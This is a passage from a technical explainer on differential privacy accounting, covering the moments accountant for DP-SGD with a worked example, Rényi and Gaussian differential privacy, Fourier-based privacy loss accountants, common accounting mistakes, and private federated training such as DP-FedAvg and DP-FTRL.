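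δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

If δ is fixed first, the same formula becomes ε = min over λ of (α(λ) + log(1/δ))/λ.

Markov's inequality is loose, so the moments accountant overestimates ε. For example, sixteen plain Gaussian releases at σ = 4 have a total α(λ) of λ(λ + 1)/2. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the best integer λ is 5, which gives ε = 5.3, while the exact value is about 4.4. Later accountants close much of this gap.

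### A training step in one dimension

We still need to find α(λ) for one step of DP-SGD. Each step adds noise to a vector with perhaps a billion coordinates, but the calculation reduces to a single coordinate. The argument below follows *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, 2019).

We measure lengths in units of the clipping bound C, so every clipped gradient has length at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The dataset D contains a certain person's record, and D′ is the same dataset without it.

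1. Fix which of the other examples are in the lot, and call the sum of their clipped gradients s. Under D′ the output is normal noise around s. Under D it is noise around s with probability 1 − q, and noise around s + g with probability q, where g is the clipped gradient of the person's record.
2. The observer doesn't know s, but assume that they do. Averaging over the possible lots can't make D and D′ easier to tell apart than they are for the worst lot.
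3. Move the origin to s and rotate the axes so that g points along the first one. Gaussian noise looks the same from every direction, so it doesn't change. In all the other coordinates the output now has the same distribution under D and D′, and these coordinates reveal nothing.
4. If g is shorter than 1, the two cases are harder to distinguish, as if someone had added extra noise. The worst case is therefore a length of exactly 1.

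What is left is a comparison between two distributions on a line:

- without the record, μ₀ = N(0, σ²);
- with the record, μ = (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²).

The analysis no longer depends on the number of parameters. The first step of the argument uses Poisson sampling, in which each example enters the lot independently. The presence of one record therefore gives no information about which other examples are in the lot, so s has the same distribution whether or not that record is present.

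The definition of α(λ) takes the larger of two moments, one for each order of the datasets. Abadi and colleagues computed both by numerical integration. Mironov and colleagues later proved that the moment with the record in D is always at least as large as the other, so only that one needs to be computed.

### Why the cost falls with q²

Write r(z) for the ratio of the density of N(1, σ²) to the density of N(0, σ²) at the point z, which is exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²)). Then μ/μ₀ = 1 + q(r − 1). An average over μ is the same as an average over μ₀ weighted by μ/μ₀, so

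exp(α(λ)) = E[(1 + q(r − 1))^(λ+1)], with z drawn from N(0, σ²).

For whole λ, the binomial theorem turns this into a finite sum:

exp(α(λ)) = 1 + (λ + 1)·q·E[r − 1] + ½λ(λ + 1)·q²·E[(r − 1)²] + …

The average of r is exactly 1, because r is a ratio of two densities and each has total probability 1. The term in q therefore vanishes. More generally the average of r^k is exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)), so E[(r − 1)²] = e^(1/σ²) − 1. Since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x,

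α(λ) ≈ q²λ(λ + 1)(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2.

For large σ, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so the result is about q² times the α(λ) of a plain Gaussian release. This is a much larger reduction than the factor of q from the sampling argument for a single step. With q = 0.01, the moment falls by a factor of about 10,000.

The size of a typical loss shows where the square comes from. At σ = 4, the loss of an unsampled release has a standard deviation of 0.25. With q = 0.01, the loss in one sampled step is log(1 + 0.01(r − 1)), and its standard deviation is about 0.0025. Over T steps the losses partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows as √T, as in a random walk. After 10,000 steps it is 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25, the same as for one unsampled release.

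### The worked example

Abadi and colleagues' example uses q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000 steps, which is 100 passes over the data. We have e^(1/16) − 1 = 0.0645, and q²T = 1. To second order, the total α(λ) is 0.0322·λ(λ + 1), so

ε ≈ 0.0322(λ + 1) + 11.51/λ,

where 11.51 is log(10⁵). At λ = 19 this is 0.645 + 0.606 = 1.25.

The third-order term of the binomial sum is ⅙(λ + 1)λ(λ − 1)·q³·E[(r − 1)³]. At λ = 19 it is 1,140 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.0127, or about 0.0000145 per step. Over the whole run it adds 0.145 to α(19), and so adds 0.145/19, a little under 0.008, to ε. The total ε rounds to 1.26, the figure in the paper. Further terms don't change ε at this precision.

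The choice of λ matters, as the full sum shows:

| λ | From the steps, α(λ)/λ | From the tail bound, log(1/δ)/λ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.30 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 1.15 | 1.51 |
| 19 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| 32 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 1.45 |

A small λ gives a weak tail bound, and a large λ puts too much weight on rare, large losses. The best λ makes the two parts of ε nearly equal. The entire run has about the same ε as a single release on the whole dataset at σ = 4, which has ε = 1.23 under the same accounting.

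For their proofs, Abadi and colleagues use a simpler bound, α(λ) ≤ q²λ(λ + 1)/((1 − q)σ²) plus terms of third order. Its leading term is about twice the second-order term above, and on its own gives ε ≈ 1.77 in this example. Mironov and colleagues prove a bound with no unspecified terms, α(λ) ≤ 2q²λ(λ + 1)/σ², for q < 1/5, σ ≥ 4 and λ not too large. It would give ε ≈ 2.53. Both bounds are safe, but they overstate the privacy loss enough that it is better to compute the sum or the integral directly.

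### Where strong composition loses a factor of seven

For the same run, strong composition gives ε = 9.34. The following steps reproduce this to within 0.02:

1. Divide δ into two halves of 5 × 10⁻⁶. One half covers failures in the individual steps. Sampling multiplies each step's δ by q, so each of the 10,000 releases can have δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻⁸.
2. At that δ₀, the standard rule for Gaussian noise, ε₀ = √(2·log(1.25/δ₀))/σ, gives ε₀ = 1.46.
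3. Multiply by q to account for sampling, which leaves 0.0146 per step.
4. Apply strong composition over 10,000 steps, with the other half of δ as the extra failure probability. The square-root term is 7.21 and the remaining term is 2.14, for a total of 9.35.

The analysis starts to lose accuracy in the second step. An ε₀ of 1.46 is nearly six standard deviations of the privacy loss, because it has to cover all but the rarest outputs. Strong composition uses only this number, so it has to allow for steps whose privacy losses are all as large as 0.0146 in either direction, although their actual standard deviation is 0.0025. It then applies its own tail bound.

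Steinke describes this as bounding the tail of the same distribution twice, once for the noise and once for the composition. Each bound contributes a factor of about √log(1/δ), and only the second is necessary. In the example, the redundant factor is √(2·log(1.25/δ₀)) = 5.8. Dividing the square-root term, 7.21, by 5.8 gives 1.24, close to the accountant's answer.

The comparison favors strong composition because multiplying by q understates the loss at ε₀ = 1.46. The exact sampling formula gives 0.032 instead of 0.0146, which raises the total to about 27.

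The gap widens as training continues. After 400 passes over the data, or 40,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues report ε = 2.55 for the accountant and 24.22 for strong composition. The second-order formula gives 2.57. Quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles the accountant's ε, as expected from a random walk. Strong composition's ε grows by a factor of 2.6, because its second term is proportional to the number of steps.

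### Theorem 1

Abadi and colleagues state the general result as their Theorem 1. There are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, with sampling probability q and T steps, for any ε < c₁q²T and any δ > 0, DP-SGD is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

σ ≥ c₂ · q√(T·log(1/δ))/ε.

The proof uses only the results above. The total α(λ) is at most about Tq²λ²/σ². If this is at most λε/2 and exp(−λε/2) is at most δ, then exp(α(λ) − λε) ≤ δ, as required. Setting λ = 2·log(1/δ)/ε meets the second condition, and the first then becomes σ ≥ 2q√(T·log(1/δ))/ε, which has the form in the theorem.

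The condition on ε comes from the expansion. Abadi and colleagues prove their bound on α(λ) for σ ≥ 1, q < 1/(16σ) and λ up to σ²·log(1/(qσ)). Beyond that λ, the higher-order terms can dominate. Substituting the values of λ and σ from the proof turns the limit on λ into ε ≤ 2q²T·log(1/(qσ)). The worked example is well inside these limits, with q below 1/64 and λ = 19 below 51. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is outside them because it is less than 1. The reduction to one dimension still holds there, but the engineer has to compute α(λ) numerically.

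With strong composition, σ would have to be larger by a factor of √log(T/δ), the redundant factor from the worked example. This factor depends on T because each step's δ₀ has to be small enough for the failure probabilities of all T steps to add up to at most δ.

The theorem also helps in choosing the lot size L. For a fixed σ and privacy budget, q²T has to stay constant, so a run can have about 1/q² steps. One pass over the data takes 1/q steps, so the run can make about 1/q = N/L passes, which is 100 at q = 0.01 but only 10 at q = 0.1. Larger lots allow fewer passes but reduce the noise relative to the gradient, as explained in the previous section, so an intermediate size works best. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the best size was roughly √N, or about 245 for 60,000 images.

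### What the calculation takes for granted

The bound assumes an observer who sees every intermediate model. If a company publishes only the final model, the guarantee still holds, but the real leakage may be smaller than ε.

The accountant's bound holds only if the observer does not know which steps used the record. If the observer knew the membership of every lot, the mixture μ would separate into its two components. In the steps that included the record, the comparison would be between N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²), with no benefit from sampling. In the worked example, a record is used in about 100 steps, so the accountant would give an ε of about 15 instead of 1.26.

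Each example also has to be sampled independently. Abadi and colleagues instead used shuffled lots in their experiments, and a later section discusses how much this matters.

Finally, the engineer has to fix σ, q and T in advance. In the additivity proof, each step can depend on earlier outputs through the parameters, but the values of α(λ) being added don't depend on those outputs. If the engineer reduces the noise after seeing that the model is learning slowly, the later values depend on earlier outputs and so become random. Abadi and colleagues mention known attacks on such careless accounting and avoid them by fixing the settings beforehand.

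If training stops early, the engineer can safely report the ε for the planned number of steps, since a shorter run reveals no more than the full one. Reporting the lower ε for the steps taken requires a separate theorem, because the decision to stop may depend on the data.

If the settings are fixed, the total ε depends on q, σ, T and δ but not on the data, so an engineer can calculate it before training starts and choose σ to meet a target.

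### Beyond noisy gradients

The definition, the additivity proof and the tail bound don't depend on gradients, so the accountant works for any sequence of noisy releases. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) applied it to voting in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. They divided the private data among 250 teacher models, which voted on the labels of public images. They added Laplace noise to the vote counts and released only the winning label. They then trained a student model on these labels without access to the private data.

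Each noisy vote satisfies ε = 0.1 with δ = 0. For 100 votes on handwritten digits, strong composition gives ε = 5.80, while Papernot and colleagues report 2.04 with the moments accountant. For 1,000 votes on photographs of house numbers, strong composition gives about 26 and the moments accountant gives 8.19. The student models reached 98.0% accuracy on the digits and 90.7% on the house numbers.

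Most of this improvement comes from a sharper bound for votes in which the teachers largely agree. A general bound for any vote with this much noise is α(λ) ≤ 0.005·λ(λ + 1), which over 100 votes gives ε ≈ 5.3, hardly better than 5.80. But if one digit leads every other by 150 votes, the noise will almost never change the winner, whether or not a given record is in the data. At λ = 8 the sharper bound for such a vote is about 0.024, compared with 0.36 from the general formula.

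Abadi and colleagues note that computing α(λ) from only a step's ε roughly recovers the strong composition theorem. The moments accountant improves on that theorem by using the moments of the actual mechanism.

Unlike DP-SGD's accounting, the sharper bound depends on how the teachers voted, so the resulting ε is itself private information. Papernot and colleagues describe how to publish ε safely by adding noise, but they report the values without it. The scale of that noise would be less than 0.5 for the digits and less than 1.0 for the house numbers.

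### What was new in 2016

Others were working with moments of the privacy loss at the same time. Dwork and Rothblum had proposed concentrated differential privacy, which requires the loss to have a small mean and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, reformulated it as zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. In the notation used here, a mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP if

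α(λ) ≤ ρλ(λ + 1) for every λ > 0.

Plain Gaussian noise meets this bound with equality at ρ = 1/(2σ²). The values of ρ add up over steps, and the total converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·log(1/δ)). Bun and Steinke also point out that strong composition loses a logarithmic factor on repeated Gaussian releases. Abadi and colleagues contributed a way to avoid this loss when each step also samples the data, and they acknowledge that avoiding it was not new in itself.

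zCDP can't do this, because it requires the bound at every λ. For very large λ, the last term of the binomial sum dominates, and α(λ) is close to λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²) − (λ + 1)·log(1/q). The first part grows with the square of λ, but the reduction from sampling grows only in proportion to λ. With q = 0.01 and σ = 4, sampling cuts α(λ) by a factor of nearly 10,000 at λ = 19 but by only 15% at λ = 1,000. No ρ below 1/(2σ²) works for all λ. *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning* (2019) draws the same conclusion: under zCDP, sampling brings no amplification.

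Very large λ corresponds to outputs so extreme that they show the record was probably in the lot. In the example, such an output requires a noise draw more than 18 standard deviations from zero, which will never happen in practice, yet under zCDP it determines ρ for every step. Over the example's 10,000 steps, ρ adds up to 312.5 and ε comes to about 430. The moments accountant can ignore these outputs because it needs a good bound at only one well-chosen λ, and the probability of anything worse is counted in δ.

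Mironov, one of Abadi's co-authors, then based a privacy definition, Rényi differential privacy, on the quantity the accountant tracks. It bounds α(λ)/λ for one value of λ at a time, so engineers can report and combine the curve of bounds across λ without converting it to ε and δ after every computation.

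## Later accountants

For the example in the previous section (q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵), the moments accountant gives ε = 1.26. The actual privacy loss is smaller, estimated at about ε = 0.94. Later accountants remove most of this overestimate without changing the training run. Part of the improvement comes from a better conversion of the moments to ε and δ, and the rest from using the whole distribution of the privacy loss instead of its moments.

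### Rényi differential privacy

Mironov's definition uses the Rényi divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let P be the distribution of the output on D, and Q the distribution on D′. The divergence of order λ + 1 is

D_{λ+1}(P‖Q) = (1/λ) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^(λ+1)].

A program satisfies Rényi differential privacy at that order, with bound r, if the divergence is at most r for every pair of neighbouring datasets. Most papers write the order as α, but here α(λ) already stands for the log moment.

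The two quantities differ only by a factor of λ. The privacy loss is c = log(P/Q), so exp(λc) = (P/Q)^λ. An average over P is the same as an average over Q weighted by P/Q, which adds one more power of the ratio:

E_P[exp(λc)] = E_P[(P/Q)^λ] = E_Q[(P/Q)^(λ+1)] = exp(λ · D_{λ+1}(P‖Q)).

Taking logarithms and the maximum over neighbouring datasets gives α(λ)/λ = D_{λ+1}, where D_{λ+1} is the maximum Rényi divergence of order λ + 1. At infinite order, the divergence equals the largest possible privacy loss, so bounding it by ε gives ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0.

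Bun and Steinke's ρ-zCDP requires the Rényi divergence of every order above 1 to be at most ρ times the order. At order λ + 1, Mironov's conversion, which is the moments accountant's tail bound in new notation, then gives ε = ρ(λ + 1) + log(1/δ)/λ. This is smallest when λ = √(log(1/δ)/ρ), which gives Bun and Steinke's conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·log(1/δ)).

Mironov wanted a definition as well as an accounting tool because δ is ambiguous. Two programs can have the same ε and δ even if one occasionally has a privacy loss slightly above ε and the other occasionally publishes a whole record. A finite Rényi bound rules out the second program because an infinite loss with any positive probability makes every moment infinite.

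A Rényi bound also limits the probability of any bad outcome. If the outcome has probability p without someone's record, its probability with the record is at most (e^r·p)^(λ/(λ+1)). In the worked example, r is 0.65 at order 20, so a probability of 1% can rise to at most 2.3%. Converting the bound to ε = 1.26 first would give a looser limit of 3.5%.

For DP-SGD, Mironov and colleagues write the binomial sum from the previous section in a form that suits a computer. For whole λ,

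exp(α(λ)) = Σₖ C(λ+1, k) · (1 − q)^(λ+1−k) · q^k · exp((k² − k)/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to λ + 1 and C(λ+1, k) is the binomial coefficient. Every term is positive, so the program can add them without the loss of precision that comes from subtracting nearly equal numbers. For fractional λ they split the number line at the point where an output is equally likely to come from a lot with the record and from a lot without it. Each side then has its own convergent series.

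### The hockey-stick divergence and a better conversion

The moments accountant's final step treats every output with a loss of at least ε as a complete failure and sets δ to the probability of such outputs. The definition of differential privacy is less strict. For a given ε, the smallest δ that works for P and Q is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε·Q(S) over all sets S. The best S contains exactly the outputs whose loss is above ε, so

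δ(ε) = E_P[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−c))].

This is called the hockey-stick divergence because the graph of max(0, x − e^ε) is flat and then rises in a straight line. An output whose privacy loss exceeds ε by 0.1 contributes only 0.095 of its probability to δ, whereas the tail bound counts all of it.

The same moments now give a smaller δ. For any λ, the quantity max(0, 1 − e^(−t)) is at most K·e^(λt), where t = c − ε is the excess loss. The smallest K that works is the maximum of e^(−λt) − e^(−(λ+1)t), which occurs where e^(−t) = λ/(λ + 1). Averaging over the outputs gives

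δ ≤ K · exp(α(λ) − λε), with K = (λ/(λ+1))^λ / (λ+1).

At λ = 16, K is about 1/45, so the bound on δ is about 45 times smaller than before. In the worked example, ε falls from 1.26 to 1.04 when λ is chosen again for the new formula.

*Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) improves Mironov's conversion by a different method, using the false positive and false negative rates that a Rényi bound permits. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of Mironov's rule, the formula above (which it credits to Balle and colleagues), and a third conversion by Asoodeh and colleagues. This third conversion improves on the formula above mainly when the moments are small, and in the worked example it also gives 1.04. Mironov's rule is still used, partly because it is easy to read. *Private Generative Bootstrap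 via Blocking* (2026) states its theorem with that rule but uses Asoodeh and colleagues' conversion in its simulations.

### What a list of moments leaves out

For the sixteen plain Gaussian releases of the previous section, the better conversion lowers ε from 5.3 to 4.7, still above the exact 4.4. The gap remains because many distributions of the privacy loss satisfy the same bound at a given λ, and the conversion has to hold for the worst of them, which is not the normal distribution that Gaussian noise produces.

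The accountant converts each value of λ separately and keeps the best result, although using several values together would help. *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy* (2026) studies how best to use the whole Rényi curve. The optimal conversion also needs orders between 0 and 1, which the usual definition of Rényi differential privacy leaves out. Without them, the conversion is looser than necessary, even for Gaussian noise.

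Moments give no useful bound for some programs. If a program publishes one of n records at random, the loss is infinite with probability 1/n, so α(λ) is infinite for every λ > 0. One such step would make the moments accountant's total for the whole computation infinite. A Rényi bound is a stronger guarantee because it rules out infinite loss, but for the same reason it can't be used for these programs. *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) mentions a variant of DP-SGD, DP-SGD-JL, that moments cannot handle for a related reason.

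### Tracking the whole distribution

The alternative is to store the privacy loss distribution, which is the probability of every possible value of the loss. The hockey-stick formula then gives the exact δ for any ε directly from this distribution.

Suppose someone answers the earlier yes/no survey twice, each time truthfully with probability 3/4. The total loss is 2·log 3 with probability 9/16, zero with probability 6/16 and −2·log 3 with probability 1/16. Only the first value exceeds ε = log 3, and its weight is 1 − e^(−log 3) = 2/3. So δ = 9/16 × 2/3 = 0.375, whereas the tail bound gives 0.56.

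Combining two distributions in this way, by adding the values and multiplying the probabilities, is called convolution. For thousands of steps with continuous noise, Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, do it numerically:

1. Choose a grid of loss values from −L to L with spacing h.
2. Compute how likely one training step is to produce a loss near each grid point. For DP-SGD the loss at output z is log(1 − q + q·exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²))), which increases with z, so the probabilities follow from the normal distribution.
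3. Apply the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that rewrites the list of probabilities as a list of frequencies. Convolution then becomes ordinary multiplication, so T steps require only raising each entry to the power T.
4. Transform back and add up the hockey-stick weights to get δ.

With n grid points, the transform takes on the order of n·log n operations, regardless of the number of steps. If the noise or the sampling probability changes during training, the program multiplies the transforms of the different steps instead. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) analyses this case in detail.

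The pair of neighbouring datasets that is easiest to distinguish at small ε may not be the easiest at large ε. Accountants therefore use a dominating pair, two distributions whose δ at every ε is at least as large as that of any pair of neighbouring datasets. Doroshenko and colleagues cite a theorem that dominating pairs can be combined step by step even if each step depends on earlier outputs. For DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, the dominating pair is the two one-dimensional distributions from the previous section, N(0, σ²) and the mixture.

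### Keeping the rounding error under control

The grid introduces errors, and underestimating ε would invalidate the guarantee. A simple way to avoid this is to round every loss up to the next grid point, which gives an upper bound on δ. But each step can then add an error of up to the grid spacing h, so the total error over T steps can reach Th.

Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, round to the nearest point instead and shift the grid slightly so that the average loss is unchanged. The errors of separate steps then have mean zero and partly cancel, so the total error grows like h√T. They prove upper and lower bounds on the true δ at every ε. Under their theorem, finding ε to within 0.01 in the worked example, with an error of 10⁻⁸ in δ, requires a spacing of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 220,000 grid points. Without the cancellation, the spacing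 would have to be 10⁻⁶, which requires about 7 million points.

The ends of the grid also introduce error, because the fast Fourier transform treats the grid as a circle. A total loss just above L reappears near −L, where it adds nothing to δ. Koskela and colleagues bound this error with the same inequality that the moments accountant uses for its final step. Gopi and colleagues suggest a Rényi accountant as one way to choose L. Computer arithmetic also limits how small δ can be, and Gopi and colleagues' software rejects any δ below 10⁻¹⁰, which is just under VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

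Doroshenko and colleagues found the best possible rounding for an upper bound. The exact δ is a convex function of e^ε, so a straight line between any two points on its curve lies on or above the curve. They compute the exact δ of one step at each grid point and join the points with straight lines. The result is the lowest curve that any distribution on the grid can have without underestimating δ. For DP-SGD with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, this method matched the accuracy of Google's software with a grid about 67 times coarser and ran about 300 times faster. It also matched Microsoft's software, which implements Gopi and colleagues' method, with a grid nearly 7 times coarser.

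There is provably no single best rounding for lower bounds on ε, so they are computed with a heuristic. A lower bound shows how much a better accountant could improve on the upper bound. In Gopi and colleagues' tests on DP-SGD, the two bounds nearly coincide, so no better accountant could lower ε noticeably for an observer who sees every intermediate model. A smaller ε for the same noise would require a different sampling scheme or a weaker observer.

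Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to accounting with the full distribution. The running time of Gopi and colleagues' method grows roughly as √T for T identical steps, and *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization* (2022) reduces this to a power of log T. Rényi accountants still have an advantage when an engineer wants to adjust the noise in response to earlier results. As of 2022, according to Doroshenko and colleagues, Rényi methods could handle steps chosen along the way, but accounting with the full distribution required the sequence of steps to be fixed in advance.

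### Gaussian differential privacy

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) describes the central limit theorem as a third approach to composition, alongside tail bounds and Fourier transforms. The sum of many small independent losses is close to normal, and one number is enough to describe a normal loss.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) calls this number μ. A program is μ-GDP if distinguishing D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as distinguishing N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) by a single draw. Gaussian noise with multiplier σ satisfies this exactly with μ = 1/σ. Over several releases, the values of μ² add up.

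One step of DP-SGD has a loss with variance of about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), from the second-order term of the previous section. Adding up T steps and taking the square root gives the rule in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019):

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

In the worked example, μ ≈ 0.254. Substituting ρ = μ²/2 into the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives ε ≈ 0.94 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An observer who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members could correctly identify about 1.9% of members.

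| Method | ε for the worked example |
|---|---|
| Strong composition | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant, original conversion | 1.26 |
| Same moments, better conversion | 1.04 |
| Central limit rule | about 0.94, not a proved bound |

By the same rule, an engineer with a privacy budget of ε = 1.26 could run about 17,000 steps instead of 10,000.

However, the rule is exact only in the limit as T grows and q√T stays constant. For a finite run, the true ε can be higher than the rule's estimate, so an engineer who publishes the estimate may claim more privacy than the run provides. Gopi and colleagues found that at σ = 0.8 and q = 0.001, the rule significantly underestimates ε, while the Rényi accountant significantly overestimates it.

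The main cause is skewness. With little noise, most steps reveal almost nothing and a few reveal a lot, and a normal distribution has too thin a tail to represent those few. The privacy loss of one step is about 17 times as skewed at σ = 0.8 as at σ = 4. In the worked example, the skewness averages out over 10,000 steps, and correcting for it adds less than 0.01 to ε. *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) develops corrections of this kind.

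### Accounting mistakes

An exact accountant still gives the wrong answer if it compares the wrong pair of distributions. The neighbouring relation is a common source of confusion. The dominating pair given above for DP-SGD applies to adding or removing a record. If neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one record for another, the two records' gradients can point in opposite directions, so Koskela and colleagues compare a mixture that includes N(1, σ²) with one that includes N(−1, σ²).

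Under swapping, the variance of one step's loss is about 2q²(e^(1/σ²) − e^(−1/σ²)), nearly four times as large as for adding or removing a record. For the worked example, the central limit approximation gives μ ≈ 0.50 and ε ≈ 2.0, compared with an ε of 0.94 for adding or removing. Koskela and colleagues' analysis of fixed-size batches drawn without replacement uses the swapping pair. An engineer who draws such batches but takes ε from an accountant for adding and removing records would therefore report less than half the ε for swapping.

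*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) uses a third relation, which replaces a record with a blank one whose gradient is always zero. For Poisson sampling, this leads to the same pair as adding or removing a record but keeps the dataset's size fixed.

Another possible mistake is to check the guarantee in only one direction. It has to hold whether D or D′ contains the extra record, and the two cases aren't symmetrical. If P is the distribution without the record, the privacy loss of one step can never exceed −log(1 − q), which is 0.01005 for q = 0.01. An accountant that checked only this direction would certify one step as private with ε ≈ 0.01 and δ = 0, even with almost no noise. In the other direction, such a step exposes the record with a probability of about 1%.

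Mironov and colleagues prove that, for DP-SGD, the direction with the record in D always gives the larger Rényi divergence, so only that direction needs to be computed. One formula in their paper prints the two distributions in the wrong order. Koskela and colleagues observe that the same direction generally gives the larger δ when the full privacy loss distribution is used, but their theorem still combines all the steps separately for each direction and takes the larger δ.

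### What the software computes

Several groups have released accountants as open-source software:

| Software | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Privacy, as of 2019 | Rényi divergences at whole and fractional orders | Upper bound |
| PLD-Accountant, from Koskela's group | Full distribution with Fourier transforms | Estimate with error bounds |
| Google's DP accounting library, as of 2022 | Full distribution, losses rounded up or down | Upper and lower bounds |
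| Microsoft's PRV Accountant, as of 2021 | Full distribution, average loss preserved | Upper and lower bounds |

Opacus, a PyTorch library for private training, is another widely known option. In October 2026, *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* extended Fourier accounting to a different way of forming batches, citing both Opacus and Google's library. For some schemes, researchers instead estimate δ by random simulation.

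The engineer has to make sure that the training code forms batches in the way the accountant's calculation assumes, because the accountant doesn't check the code.

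## Federated training with a guarantee for each person

In federated learning, a batch is a group of people's devices. Changing DP-SGD to protect everything a person contributed is comparatively easy. Getting a good guarantee is harder, because the moments accountant relies on random sampling and the server can't draw phones at random when each one is available only at certain times. A different kind of noise gives a good guarantee without random sampling, and Google has used it since 2022 to train language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard.

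### DP-FedAvg

McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, combined DP-SGD with federated averaging. Their method, DP-FedAvg, treats a person's whole update as DP-SGD treats the gradient of one example. With N users, a clipping bound C and a noise multiplier σ, one round goes like this:

1. The server includes each user independently with probability q and sends the chosen users the current parameters.
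2. Each chosen user's device trains on its own data for several steps. After every step it checks how far the parameters have moved from the ones it received. If the distance exceeds C, it scales the change back to length C.
3. The device returns the total change, which is the user's update.
4. The server adds up the updates and divides the sum by qN, the expected number of users.
5. The server adds normal noise with standard deviation σC/(qN) to every coordinate of this average, then adds the result to the parameters.

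One person can change the sum in step 4 by a vector of length at most C, no matter how much they typed or how many local steps their device took. A round is therefore equivalent, for the privacy analysis, to a DP-SGD step with people in place of examples, so the moments accountant applies unchanged.

The divisor in step 4 is fixed so that one person's presence changes only the sum. McMahan and colleagues also analyse a version that divides by the number of users who actually took part, with a lower limit on the divisor, but their bound on its sensitivity is twice as large. The fixed divisor worked just as well in their experiments.

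They tested the method on next-word prediction, using public Reddit posts by 763,430 users with 1,600 tokens each. A guarantee for single words would be useless for protecting a person with that much text, because the simple rule for groups multiplies ε by 1,600. The model was a recurrent network with 1.35 million parameters, small enough for a phone. Accuracy in the table is the share of words for which the model's top prediction was correct after 5,000 rounds. All the private rows use σ = 1.

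| Expected users per round | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100, without privacy | – | 17.62% |
| 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

At ε = 4.6, privacy lowered accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. McMahan and colleagues had seen a loss of 2.5 points from training on the wrong kind of text, so private training on the right text could easily be the better choice. The main drawback was the extra computation. With C = 15, the noise in the average is 0.15 per coordinate for 100 users but only 0.003 for 5,000, so the private run used rounds of 5,000 users and needed about 60 times as much computation as the ordinary one.

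The private accuracies are estimates. McMahan and colleagues trained with about 100 users per round to save computation, but added only as much noise as a large round would need, then calculated ε for the large round. This works if the number of users affects accuracy only through the noise. They checked this with 1,250 users per round and got almost the same accuracy curve as with 100.

With 100 million users and the same 5,000 per round, ε would fall from 4.6 to 1.2, because each person would be much less likely to be in any given round.

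### Why phones can't be sampled

These guarantees depend heavily on q. In the run with 5,000 users per round, each person takes part in about 33 rounds on average. If an observer knew which rounds those were, the same noise would give an ε of about 50 instead of 4.6.

In a data centre, an engineer can draw each batch at random, but a phone offers to take part only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. McMahan and Thakurta (2022) explain in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* that sampling these phones precisely and uniformly would be complex and hard to verify. The number of available phones varies widely, as does each phone's chance of being available. Someone who charges their phone at the same time every night is more likely to be in some rounds than in others, and an observer who knows this habit can guess which.

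Sometimes too few phones are available for the server to sample at random. If a round needs 1,000 phones and only 1,000 are available, the server has to use all of them or wait.

Researchers had proposed a protocol called random check-ins, in which each phone randomises when it takes part. According to McMahan and Thakurta, it would have required complex changes to Google's production system, and its privacy gain would still have depended on many phones being available. Google deployed DP-FedAvg on phones in 2020 without a meaningful formal guarantee, relying instead on tests of whether the model had memorised anything.

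### Protecting running sums instead of gradients

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021), in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling*, removed the need for sampling by changing how the noise in different rounds is related. After t rounds of gradient descent with step size η, the parameters are

θ_t = θ_0 − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_t),

where g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradients of the separate rounds. The model depends only on the running sum. Large errors in individual gradients do little harm if they cancel in the sum.

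The method is called DP-FTRL, after "follow the regularised leader", a rule from online learning. The rule picks the parameters θ that minimise s_t·θ + (κ/2)‖θ‖², where s_t is the running sum and κ sets the penalty on large parameters. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = −s_t/κ, which is gradient descent from zero with step size 1/κ.

Suppose for now that each person takes part in only one round, and measure lengths in units of C. If every round adds independent noise with σ = 1, the noise in the running sum has standard deviation √t after t rounds. Adding separate noise to each running sum is no better, because a person who took part in the first round affects all n running sums. The sensitivity is then √n, and every sum needs noise of that size.

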